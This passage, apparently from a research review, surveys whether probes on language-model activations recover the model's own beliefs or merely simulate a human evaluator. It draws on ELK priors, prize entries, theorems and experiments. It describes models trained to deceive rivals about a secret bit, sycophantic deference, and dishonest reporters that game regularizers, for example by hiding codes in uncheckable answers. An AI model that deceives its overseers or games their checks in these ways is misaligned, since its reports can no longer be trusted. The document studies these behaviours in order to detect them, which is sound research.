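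They also told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a user would expect false statements from it. A probe that tracked only truth and a probe that tracked only what the user expected would rank these statements in opposite orders, so one would have an AUROC near 0 and the other near 1. The ordinary truth probes again scored about 0.55, so they matched neither.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all these kinds of data, it did well on each. So a direction that handled the difficult cases existed, but fitting a probe to ordinary labels didn't find it. This is evidence against relying on the usual fitting procedure to break ties in favour of B, but not evidence that the procedure selects H, because the failed probes didn't consistently follow the user either.

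The model's own belief may also have changed. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a model often defers to a user because it treats the user's claim as evidence and gives it too much weight. They tested four recent commercial models on multiple-choice questions and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The claim changed more answers when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. The results were similar whether the model was told that the user or only a private grader would see its answer.

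The two kinds of deference also varied together. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and a credible source's in 27%, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. When Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

If a user's claim changes the model's estimate, then B should change its answer too, and the question no longer separates B from H. A low AUROC on sycophantic answers could mean that the probe is working. Which answer counts as the belief depends on the definition. The default belief of von Klinski and colleagues is closer to what the model said before the user spoke. Friedl and colleagues define belief by the model's representation of the world, which allows the user's claim to change it. Developers who want to know whether the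 diamond is there would usually prefer the model's estimate from before a mistaken guard gave an opinion.

### How salience varies between models

When both features exist and the prior penalizes large weights, it favours the more salient one. Salience can differ greatly between models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, looked for the direction that best separates responses in which a model gives in to the user from those in which it stands firm. This direction accounted for 0.1% of the variance in activations in Gemma-3-12B and 84.7% in Llama-3.1-8B.

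Suppose a feature for the model's own belief accounted for 5% of the variance in both models, and each probe had to produce equally large scores. In Gemma, the squared norm of a belief probe would be 50 times smaller than that of a probe for giving in, while in Llama it would be about 17 times larger. The same simplicity prior on the weights would therefore favour the belief probe in Gemma and the other probe in Llama.

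The real gap between B and H could be much smaller. The direction that Baez and colleagues found tracks whether the model gave in, not what the user believes. They also selected the responses so that the model gave in half the time, which may have increased the direction's share of the variance. But developers don't have to guess which candidate a norm prior would favour, because they can measure the salience of any feature for which they have examples.

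The human simulator in Christiano's argument is harder to measure. Bob, Darwin and the mistaken expert all appear in the prompt, but the evaluator in the vault story may not. A model could have learned about that evaluator only from the labels and feedback it received in training. If the model has no linear feature for the evaluator's beliefs, H is not among the candidates and the 9,000 bits are irrelevant. Developers could look for such a feature by training a model with an evaluator whose mistakes they know, never mentioning the evaluator in the prompts, and testing whether a probe can predict those mistakes on new questions.

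## Can the prior be changed so that it does not favour the human simulator?

Labels on which the belief probe B and the human simulator H agree don't change the prior odds between them, so developers need either a different kind of label or a different prior. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule out a better prior, because it covers only training strategies that are indifferent between equally capable systems. Most proposals for such a prior date from 2021 and 2022 and concern reporters that can reason for themselves. Researchers tested these proposals by argument, with one person proposing a prior and another looking for a dishonest reporter that it would still favour over an honest one. A good counterexample shows that the prior can't guarantee honesty, but it gives little idea of how often the prior would fail in practice.

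### Two heads that have to agree

Christiano's 9,000-bit gap comes from specifying what words mean, although the world model already contains people who use them correctly. He therefore proposed a prior that specifies the meanings first and then uses them to shorten the description of those people.

The prior applies to a model with two output heads. An honest head gives the real answer to a question, and a mimicking head gives the answer that people would write down. The prior corresponds to building this model at random in two stages:

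1. Draw both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions.
2. Draw the other half, including the people, and keep redrawing it until the two heads agree on every training question.

Call the two sets of parameters θ₁ and θ₂. For any θ₂ that makes the heads agree,

P(θ₂ | θ₁, heads agree) = P(θ₂ | θ₁) / P(heads agree | θ₁)

Redrawing therefore saves −log₂ P(heads agree | θ₁) bits, which is a lot if agreement is rare. Suppose the world model takes N bits, the honest head 10,000 and the human simulator's head 1,000, as in Christiano's original example. The first stage then takes N/2 + 11,000 bits, and the second would take N/2 without redrawing, for a total of N + 11,000. If a random human model has a 2^−10,000 chance of using language the way the honest head does, redrawing saves 10,000 bits. This reduces the total to N + 1,000, the same as for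 a human simulator on its own, so the odds are even instead of 2^9,000 to 1 in the human simulator's favour.

The honest model can't do better than this tie. The second stage can make the heads agree by building a copy of the honest head into the world model, where the mimicking head will read its answers. That takes about 10,000 bits, so the chance of agreement is at least about 2^−10,000 and the saving is at most about 10,000 bits. The saving is smaller if random world models tend to contain competent speakers, because the heads then agree more often.

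To break the tie, Christiano suggested adding some labels from a more careful process, which uses extra records and AI assistance to catch the ordinary evaluators' mistakes. These labels rule out a simulator of the ordinary evaluators. They don't rule out a simulator of the careful process, which he supposed would take 2,000 bits:

| What the model contains | Bits for the heads | Bits saved | Total | Fits the careful labels? |
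|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mimic | 1,000 | 0 | N + 1,000 | No |
| Careful mimic | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 | Yes |
| Honest head alone | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 | Yes |
| Honest head and ordinary mimic | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 | Yes |

The model with an honest head now leads by 1,000 bits. Christiano called the assumptions behind this result "somewhat-heroic". The careful process must be harder to describe than the ordinary one, and the training questions must be varied enough to pin down the whole of language. Agreement between a careful and an ordinary mimic must also be fairly common, since otherwise that pair would also have a large saving.

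### Rivals that use the same discount

Redrawing lets a model meet any rare condition with little loss of prior probability, whether or not the condition relates to honesty. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger illustrates this by replacing the second head with a yes/no check. The first-stage parameters specify the check, and the second stage has to pass it on the whole training set.

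A human simulator can then move its entire world model into the second stage and check whether that model predicts one part of each training input from the other part. Almost no random world model would pass, so the simulator saves a huge number of bits. An honest model can use the same check, but a world model that passes it probably has to represent language correctly already, so agreement between the heads is no longer surprising and saves few additional bits. If the prediction check saves S bits, the simulator needs N + 1,000 − S bits and a model with only an honest head needs N + 10,000 − S, which restores the gap of 9,000 bits.

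Hubinger proposes applying the check to every possible input instead of the training set. A rival that exploits the data must then specify which inputs are real, which might take as many bits as the world model itself. But no human can answer every possible question, so the heads should have to agree only on inputs where the human ought to understand the question. If the check uses the human model to identify those inputs, a model of a human who understands nothing passes the check on every input. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem.

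A model of an ignorant human would give useless answers and fail to fit the labels, but that doesn't help, because the saving depends on how likely a random human model is to pass the check before the labels are considered. If an ignorant human takes 500 bits to specify, that chance is at least 2^−500, so the honest model saves at most about 500 bits instead of 10,000. Hubinger considered this essentially fatal to the repaired version, though he thought it might be possible to define a set of basic factual questions without consulting the human model.

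The count also leaves out any penalty for how the parameters are divided between the two stages. Christiano's half-and-half division suits a penalty on squared weights, which is lowest when the computation is spread evenly. An honest model that puts only the people in the second stage might divide its parameters less evenly and so incur an extra penalty. Since the two models are otherwise tied, even 20 extra bits would make the prior favour the simulator. Hubinger had no satisfactory solution to this either, but suggested that networks that can grow, with a penalty proportional to their size, would avoid the problem.

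### Penalizing computation

Another approach penalizes a reporter for the computation it uses, including the human simulator's extra reasoning about the evaluator. Whether the translator gets the smaller penalty depends on the size of the model. Suppose the evaluator's inference takes a billion steps, and the translator has to check a million places in the model's representation of the vault. The translator then uses a thousand times less computation. If a later model represents the vault in so much detail that the translator must check a trillion places, the simulator uses a thousand times less, because the evaluator's inference still takes a billion steps.

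Christiano and colleagues saw a possible way around this. Working out everything that follows from some evidence can take exponentially long, so on hard questions the simulator may have to keep computing to get more labels right. The translator can reuse the model's inference, which improves as the model grows. The translator's advantage might last, but only if the training set contains questions that it gets right and a quick simulation gets wrong. Hard questions don't help if the model can't answer them either. For example, if the model can't read an encrypted message, the translator does no better than the simulator on questions about it. And if a moderate amount of inference is enough to match every label, the simulator's computation stops growing, and the translator needs more computation than the simulator once the model is large enough.

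*Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) is more sceptical, partly because a strong penalty on running time favours memorization. A table of stored answers handles every training question almost instantly and is useless for any other. To exclude such tables, the prior has to penalize length as well, and that brings back the translator's original disadvantage. Suppose a reporter of length L that takes T steps has a total penalty of

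L + λT bits

where λ sets the price of a step. The effect of λ is easiest to see with made-up numbers:

| Reporter | Length in bits | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Direct translator | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Table of answers | 10,000,000 | 100 |

The translator beats the simulator if λ is above about 0.000009 and beats the table if λ is below about 10, so developers would have plenty of room for error in choosing λ. But if the translator needed a trillion steps, it would be both longer and slower than the simulator, and no value of λ would make the prior favour it.

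Counting logic gates removes the need to choose λ. A long computation needs many gates, and every gate has to be described, so the size of a circuit reflects both speed and description length. *Musings on the Speed Prior* considers this the best solution to the tuning problem, but gives no reason to think that circuit size balances the two in the right way for honesty.

Penalizing computation could also make a system worse at its ordinary task. In one of Hubinger's examples, a model learns to predict balls bouncing in a box. If only neighbouring balls collide during training, the fastest program checks only neighbours for collisions and fails when the balls start to mix. More varied training data would reduce this problem.

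A related penalty applies to reporters that read the late stages of the model's computation. If the model works through events in order, it represents a theft before it finishes predicting the footage, so a direct translator can answer early, while a simulator seems to need the complete footage. Christiano and colleagues found an exception, in which a robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is complete, the model can tell that the human will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers as early as possible would therefore give the human's answer.

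### Credit for depending on the model

A direct translator works with only one model, because it relies on where that model stores each fact, whereas a human simulator that does its own inference works with almost any model that predicts the same footage. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing reporters that work with many models, but a simulator can avoid the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected model and giving nonsense answers if it isn't.

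The circuit distillation prior is a more careful version of the idea. Let c be the number of gates in a circuit, f a reporter and M the model. Up to a constant, the penalty is approximately

c(f) − c(smallest model with which f still answers correctly)

The second term is a credit. For the direct translator f₊, the smallest such model is normally M itself, since the translator computes almost none of the answers on its own. The human simulator f₋ needs only the part of M that represents people. The translator therefore has the lower penalty if

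c(f₊) < c(f₋) + c(M_rest)

where M_rest is everything in M apart from its model of people. Under a plain circuit prior, the condition would be c(f₊) < c(f₋), so the translator gets a head start equal to the size of M_rest.

Suppose a model has 100 million gates, of which 20 million represent people, and that the translator has 150 million gates and the simulator 90 million. The plain prior favours the simulator by 60 million bits. With the credits, the translator's penalty is 150 − 100 = 50 million and the simulator's is 90 − 20 = 70 million, so the prior favours the translator. But if the simulator has only 30 million gates, its penalty is 10 million and the prior favours it again. In general, the prior fails when the translator is larger than the simulator by more than the size of M_rest. This could happen with a compact model that represents the world in a way that is very hard to put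 into human terms.

A simulator no longer gains by testing whether M is the expected model. Comparing M with a stored copy earns one gate of credit for each gate compared, but each comparison also adds at least one gate to the simulator's size. The simulator would gain only if a short test could verify many gates at once. Such a test would reduce the translator's initial advantage to the size of the test, but would not eliminate it.

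### Entries for the ELK prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, the group behind the vault example, offered prizes for new ways to elicit latent knowledge. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. Many entries were regularizers, which are penalties or rewards added to the training objective that act much like a prior.

Several entries rewarded reporters for giving different answers in situations with identical footage, which the human simulator does not do. The reply was that a dishonest reporter can use the model's internal state as a random seed, reading arbitrary numbers from the activations to pick one of the situations a human would consider compatible with the footage. Its answers then vary without reporting what the model represents.

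Another entry required answers to change gradually. Suppose a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera faster at each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. The translator gives almost the same answer about the ninth attempt as about the tenth, but the simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". However, small changes in a model's activations need not correspond to small changes in the world. If the model stores its knowledge as something like sentences, adding a "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning, so the translator's answer must change abruptly too.

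Other families of entries failed in similar ways:

| What the regularizer rewards | A dishonest reporter that also earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Answers that help a second AI with some task | One that hides a code in answers nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon |
| Being hard to turn into a predictor of human behaviour | A human simulator in scrambled form |
| Reading few of the model's activations | One that stops reading once it can tell what the human will believe |
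| Plausible answers after developers alter the model's state | One that recognizes the alteration and simulates a human reasoning about the altered case |
| Small changes from an honest reporter for a weaker model | One that adds a simulator when the model acquires a new way of making predictions |

These counterexamples are worst cases, and most of them assume that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to some of the proposals they defeat because defeating those proposals required additional pessimistic assumptions.

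One group of entries proposes training on labels from increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that the model extrapolates to the truth. The model might instead learn to simulate an evaluator slightly better than the best one in the training set. Marking each label with its evaluator's quality prevents this shortcut, but the developers then have to ask for a quality that never occurred in training, and the data don't determine what the model will do in that case. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains language models on a range of oversight quality and asks them for the judgment of an ideal evaluator when they are in use, so the same objection applies.

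Choosing reporters that agree with each other doesn't solve the problem either. The Alignment Research Center points out that if training favours particular human simulators, selecting for agreement will favour those simulators more than any direct translators in the group.

### Scores for a fixed list of probes

Linear probes can't scramble themselves, store tables of answers or run their own simulations, so several of the counterexamples don't apply to them, and neither do some of the arguments for honesty. Developers could calculate some of these priors if they had a finished language model and a fixed list of probes, but others remain theoretical.

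The two-headed prior is in the second group. Its savings come from imagining random replacements for the model's knowledge of people, but in a finished model that knowledge is fixed. Christiano hoped that a modified training procedure could approximate the prior, but that would train a new model rather than weight probes on an existing one.

A prior on computation is easy to calculate, but all linear probes on a layer use the same amount of computation. The amount differs only between layers, and only if developers include the language model's computation up to that layer. A penalty of one bit per layer would favour a probe on layer 12 over one on layer 20 by 2⁸, or 256 to 1. This is a gradual version of Mallen and colleagues' early-layer rule, which has some support from their experiments. However, as the careful robber example illustrates, a model could also compute the human's belief first.

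For a linear probe, a prior that rewards continuity, meaning gradual changes in its answers, is a prior on the size of the weights. For two similar texts with activations x and x′, the probe's score before the squeezing step changes by w·(x − x′). The average squared change over many such pairs is wᵀCw, where C is the average of (x − x′)(x − x′)ᵀ. The pairs of texts that the developers chose therefore determine how the size of the weights is measured.

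Sensitivity is also simple to measure, for example as the variance of a probe's answers across situations with the same footage. But a linear probe can score well without being designed to game the measure. If an irrelevant feature, such as the time of day, is constant in the labelled questions but varies elsewhere, adding it to H leaves the fit unchanged and makes the answers vary.

The circuit distillation prior requires the smallest model with which a probe still works. Nobody can search all possible models, but developers could delete parts of the language model as long as the probe still answers the labelled questions correctly. This resembles circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a model that perform a given task. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) proposes better ways of selecting the connections to keep, but it describes circuit discovery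 as one of the main challenges in understanding models' mechanisms. Any estimate of the credit would therefore be rough.

The credit might also go to the wrong probe. A reporter that simulates a human does most of the computation itself, so it depends on little of the model. A linear H, however, relies on the model to compute the human's belief. If the model does this by first working out the truth and then adjusting it for what the human missed, H depends on everything that B depends on, plus the adjustment. The prior would then favour H.

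To turn any of these scores into a prior, developers must also choose a scaling factor λ. If R(k) is the penalty for probe k, the prior weight of k is proportional to 2^(−λR(k)), and the prior odds in favour of B over H are 2^(λ(R(H) − R(B))). If R(H) − R(B) = 5, λ = 0.2 gives odds of 2 to 1 and λ = 4 gives odds of about a million to one. Developers can't tell which value is better from labels on which B and H agree. They could choose λ using models trained to have a known belief and a known human simulator, but they would have to assume that the same value suits the model they care about.

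## Can held-out labels find the probe that reports the model's beliefs?

If developers can't find a prior that reliably favours B, they can look for labels that do. The labels must be for separating questions and must not come from the judgment that H simulates.

### What one label is worth

If B and H are both 90% confident in every answer, a label on a separating question is worth log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and every other label leaves the odds at the prior. How many labels it takes to overturn a prior in favour of H depends on the size of the gap and on the probes' confidence:

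| Confidence of both probes | Bits per separating label | Labels to overturn 10 bits | Labels to overturn 9,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.22 | 9 | 7,363 |
| 0.9 | 3.17 | 4 | 2,840 |
| 0.99 | 6.63 | 2 | 1,358 |

These counts assume that every label favours B. Labels from the person whom H simulates favour H instead, except when that person makes a mistake that H doesn't predict. Three labels on which that person was fooled add about 9.5 bits in favour of H. This widens a 10-bit gap to 19.5 bits, so developers need seven trusted labels to overturn it instead of four.

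A trusted label favours whichever probe gives the correct answer. If the model is right on 80% of the separating questions, trusted labels favour B by an average of 0.6 × 3.17, or 1.9 bits each, so closing a 9,000-bit gap takes about 4,730 labels. If the model is right on only 40%, the labels favour H by an average of 0.63 bits each, even if B reports the model's beliefs perfectly.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the available information settles the answer and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. So trusted labels are the best evidence for B on questions where the model has all the information it needs and the human doesn't.

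### Two theorems about feedback

Friedl and colleagues also study how feedback affects agents that learn from it. They represent the world as a causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects with separate nodes for the agent's answer, its reward, and the evaluator, who may not observe the truth. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An agent is robustly capable if it adopts the best policy for earning this reward however the conditions change.

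Their first theorem concerns learnable mistakes, which are cases where, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable true answer. If such a mistake occurs during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, the general version of the human simulator. Suppose an agent can tell that the vault's camera shows a fake and is 95% sure that the evaluator will write "true". The expected reward is 0.95 for answering "true" and 0.05 for answering honestly.

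Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the evaluator errs on 10% of questions and nothing the agent observes helps predict which ones, the honest answer earns 0.9 on average and the opposite answer earns 0.1. Similarly, if 10% of the trusted labels are wrong at random and the model is always right on separating questions, the labels still favor B on average, though the evidence falls from 3.17 bits per label to 2.54.

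The second theorem assumes perfect feedback during training. The training strategy may still produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes under some other conditions and the strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training. The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable true answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. Both goals have the same best policies in training, so an agent with the second goal passes every test. The proof shows that the risk exists, but not how large it is.

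Both theorems assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so the translation problem from Christiano's argument doesn't arise. Each question is only about the value of one variable, and the agent gives a single best guess instead of a probability. The first theorem also requires that the agent's answer affect nothing except its reward and that the best policy change when the world changes. Even then, it holds only for "almost all" such environments, because it relies on an earlier proof that highly capable agents must have accurate models of their world.

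The argument behind the second theorem applies directly to probes, since B and H tie in the same way whether they read activations or text. The first theorem applies less well because a linear probe, unlike a capable agent, can't learn to simulate its evaluator. If the model doesn't already represent the evaluator's verdict, learnable mistakes lower B's score without creating an H to replace it.

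Developers can also use evidence other than held-out labels, such as which layer a probe reads or whether changing the activations along its direction changes the model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from interpretability methods to future work.

### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

Jayabahu studied the tie in a controlled game. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt changes the letters and their meanings on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by always detecting the same letter.

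On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted to one is also fitted to the other. On rival trials they are opposites, so if a probe fitted on ally trials is tested there, its AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. An AUROC of 0 for truth would mean that the probe ranks the prescribed answers perfectly, not that the model no longer represents the truth.

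In the main experiment, Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, until it gave a false answer on every rival trial. A truth probe fitted to the final layer on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations. Other models gave more varied results:

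| Model and how it learned to deceive | False answers to rivals | AUROC, fitted on ally trials | AUROC, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructions only | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models didn't really learn to deceive. They gave every rival the same value regardless of the secret bit, so their answers were false about half the time. Their ally-fitted probes mostly followed the truth, although the fitting labels had the same ambiguity as in the other models. So identical labels can lead to either kind of probe, depending on the activations and the fitting procedure.

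The probe fitted on both kinds of trial also had more examples, about 700 compared with about 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. The experiment shows that the true bit was still readable from the final layer, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Another 350 ally trials might have moved the fitted direction, but they couldn't have given any evidence about which of the two labels it followed.

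The prompt stated the bit, which is a more serious limitation because the successful probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt instead of anything resembling a belief. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which suggests it was reading the result of a computation. In a second run, the ally-fitted probe fell to 0.374 at layer 40. But that model deceived rivals only 54.5% of the time, and no model that had to infer the bit deceived reliably.

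Reading the bit with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the successful probe's direction, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful. A stronger push on Qwen2.5-14B had a larger effect, but the push was the same on every trial, so it may have favoured one answer whether or not it was true.

Validation failed most clearly with Llama-3.1-8B, which Jayabahu instructed, in 15 different wordings, to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe under a reference wording and froze it, and refitted a probe on the ally trials of each new wording. Under one new wording, the frozen and refitted probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080.

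If both probes had given their answers with equal confidence, they would have fit the held-out labels equally well, and Bayesian averaging would have kept them at their prior weights. But freezing a probe doesn't always solve this problem. On the reward-trained Gemma, a probe fitted where the prompt stated the bit and then frozen fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

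The rival explanation in these experiments is that the probe tracks the prescribed answer rather than an evaluator's beliefs, so the experiments don't show that a human simulator exists. Fitting a probe on both kinds of trial also requires labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have if they haven't yet caught the model deceiving anyone.

### Correct answers and the model's own verdict

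Even perfectly accurate truth labels would not show what the model believes. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined cases where truth and belief seem to differ. In one example, a model calculates 14 × 14 and answers 197, then gives "yes" a probability of 0.86 when asked whether its answer is correct. Lu compared wrong answers that a model endorsed with correct answers that it rejected. A probe for correctness should score the rejected answers higher, and a probe for the model's own verdict should do the opposite.

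Lu built probes from correctness labels alone, by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from those for right ones. The activations came from the end of each answer, before the model was asked to judge it. Lu then applied probes built on mathematics problems to questions about film actors, and vice versa, in four models of up to 14 billion parameters. In all eight tests, the probes tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. So the probes followed the model's verdict more than the truth, even though they were trained on true/false labels.

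This is encouraging for developers who want B, but choosing probes by their fit to trusted labels penalizes a probe for reporting the model's belief whenever the model confidently endorses a wrong answer. If the list included a probe that got these cases right with 90% confidence, it would gain 3.17 bits on B each time. Developers would then be selecting for accuracy, which may be what they want for the vault but not for detecting whether a model is lying.

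Using the model's own verdicts as labels would avoid this penalty, but only if the model reports them honestly, and a developer who could count on that would have less need for a probe. Lu's tests also cover only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and where its verdict had at least 70% confidence either way. Lu adds that such a verdict may express commitment to an answer the model has already given rather than a belief it held beforehand.

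### Fit without labels

If trustworthy labels are scarce, developers could instead look for a property that beliefs have and other features lack. Contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues, uses consistency. It turns each question into a pair of texts, x⁺ ending in "yes" and x⁻ ending in "no", and trains a probe p to minimize

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The loss uses no labels, so developers can calculate it even for tampered footage.

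B and H have the same loss there. For "Is the diamond still there?", B outputs 0.1 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no", while H outputs 0.9 and 0.1. For both, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.1² = 0.01. A mistaken person's beliefs can be as consistent as a model's, so turning the loss into a likelihood would not change the odds between B and H. The loss can still eliminate some bad candidates, such as a probe that outputs 0.9 for both texts, whose loss is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

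Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can have zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. The probe outputs 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. They also proved that if the loss treats the two answers symmetrically, then for any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, another probe sorts them that way with the same loss. These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them.

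To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes trained on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, sorted the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of a character, Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. The probes may not have detected her opinion as such, since a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matched the one at the end of the prompt.

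In a subtler test, the prompt showed only that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, without stating her answer to the question being asked. Almost half of the probes trained with the consistency loss gave Alice's answer on companies, although they differed from the others only in their random starting weights. Two other label-free methods mostly gave the correct answer. Ordinary probes trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, because the labels in those experiments separated the truth from the distraction.

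Later methods use a richer notion of coherence. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. The score of a set is

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

where mutual predictability is the sum of each label's log-probability given all the others, and α sets its importance. Training on the resulting labels matched training on correct ones for mathematics and common misconceptions. On a task where models are better than people, guessing the gender of a blog's author, the method reached 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators. A label-free method can therefore find something better than human judgment.

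Wen and colleagues' method worked where the wanted concept was already prominent in the model, but did no better than guessing when they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Canavan and colleagues tested more label-free methods, as well as probes trained on easy labelled questions, on data with competing features. On a set of political statements, most methods did well when prompted about political leaning and badly when prompted about factual accuracy. Weights set on easy labelled tasks couldn't correct a similar preference for a human's beliefs over the model's if the two agree on those tasks.

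### Choosing questions for a few trusted labels

Picking held-out questions at random wastes most of the labels when the candidates usually agree. Jayabahu calculates that collecting 25 trials on which two candidate labels differ takes, on average, 100 trials if they agree 75% of the time, 500 if they agree 95% of the time, and 2,500 if they agree 99% of the time.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) instead train several predictors that all fit the labelled data but give different answers on unlabelled examples from the new setting. They then request labels for the examples on which the predictors disagree most, measured by Σ|pᵢ − pⱼ| over all pairs of predictors. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, one labelled photograph of a cow in a desert shows which predictor recognizes the animal and which recognizes the background.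 In tests where a misleading feature matched the training labels perfectly, their method with 4 new labels outperformed two other methods that had 128.

Anyone can label a cow in a desert, but labelling the vault's tampered footage requires someone to open the vault. Total disagreement also doesn't account for how much weight each probe still has. It is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.6 both for the tampered footage, on which only B outputs 0.1, and for a plainly visible robbery on which only S outputs 0.9. After the 20 labels in the earlier example, S had a weight of only 0.0007, so a label for the visible robbery would provide an average of just 0.002 bits of information about which probe is right, compared with 0.53 bits for the tampered footage.

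Uncertainty sampling, a more common method, requests labels where a single model's probability is closest to 0.5. It would miss the tampered footage, where B and H are both confident. It would find that footage if applied to the average of the probes, but it would also pick questions on which every probe outputs 0.5, and labels for those can't help tell the probes apart.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested uncertainty sampling for a budget split between accurate labels and weak ones that cost a tenth as much. It helped only at a medium budget, enough for 257 accurate labels, where it raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. About nine tenths of the labels in the best mixture at that budget were weak. That ratio is a poor guide for choosing between B and H, because weak labels from a fooled evaluator count as evidence for the wrong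 probe on the questions that separate the two.

A strong simplicity prior can also discourage developers from running a useful test. If H starts 10 bits ahead, those 0.53 bits shrink to about 0.002, and developers going by that figure would decide that opening the vault isn't worthwhile. When the prior gap rests on a debatable choice of code, it makes more sense to choose questions as if the surviving probes had equal weights, and to apply the prior only when calculating the final answer.

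Good questions also need a source of truth that the evaluator lacks. Developers can stage a theft, plant a subtle flaw in code, or ask about an event whose outcome they will learn later. They should choose cases in which the model probably has enough information to know the answer, since its honest mistakes count against B. They should also vary the deception, because a probe that has learned to recognize one camera trick may fail on the next. Four trusted labels from the same trick may provide little more evidence than one, which would leave H ahead by about 114 to 1 because of its 10-bit head start. Four labels from unrelated tricks would put B ahead by about 6 to 1.

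## What happened when researchers weighted many probes instead of picking one?

No published experiment seems to have applied Bayesian model averaging to rival truth probes on one language model. In the closest experiments, Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 probes at a time, weighting them by their agreement with each other or by their success on an easy task. These weights aren't posterior probabilities, because neither rule uses a prior or a likelihood. But the experiments do test the hope behind averaging, that at least one of many probes tracks the truth and that the weights let it influence the result.

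### How the ensembles worked

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B without any assistant training. As in contrast-consistent search, Canavan and colleagues turned each question into a pair of texts with opposite answers. They took the activations at the last token and subtracted the average for each ending, so that the difference between the two would reflect more than the final word. A probe with weights w then scored the question as

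s = w·(φ⁺ − φ⁻)

where φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the two adjusted lists of activations. The candidates were either random directions or principal components, which are the directions along which φ⁺ − φ⁻ varies most. Each ensemble added up the weighted scores of 128 or 256 of them.

One method set the weights without labels. It added the probes one at a time, giving each new probe a weight of +1 if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the training questions and −1 if it didn't. This stops the probes from cancelling each other out, but whatever feature dominates the ensemble early on determines the signs of the later weights.

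The other way used labels from an easy task, judging statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two". If A_k is the AUROC of probe k on that task, its weight is

e^((A_k − 0.5)/0.1) / Σ_j e^((A_j − 0.5)/0.1)

This formula is called a softmax, and the 0.1 is its temperature. At a lower temperature, the best probes get more of the weight.

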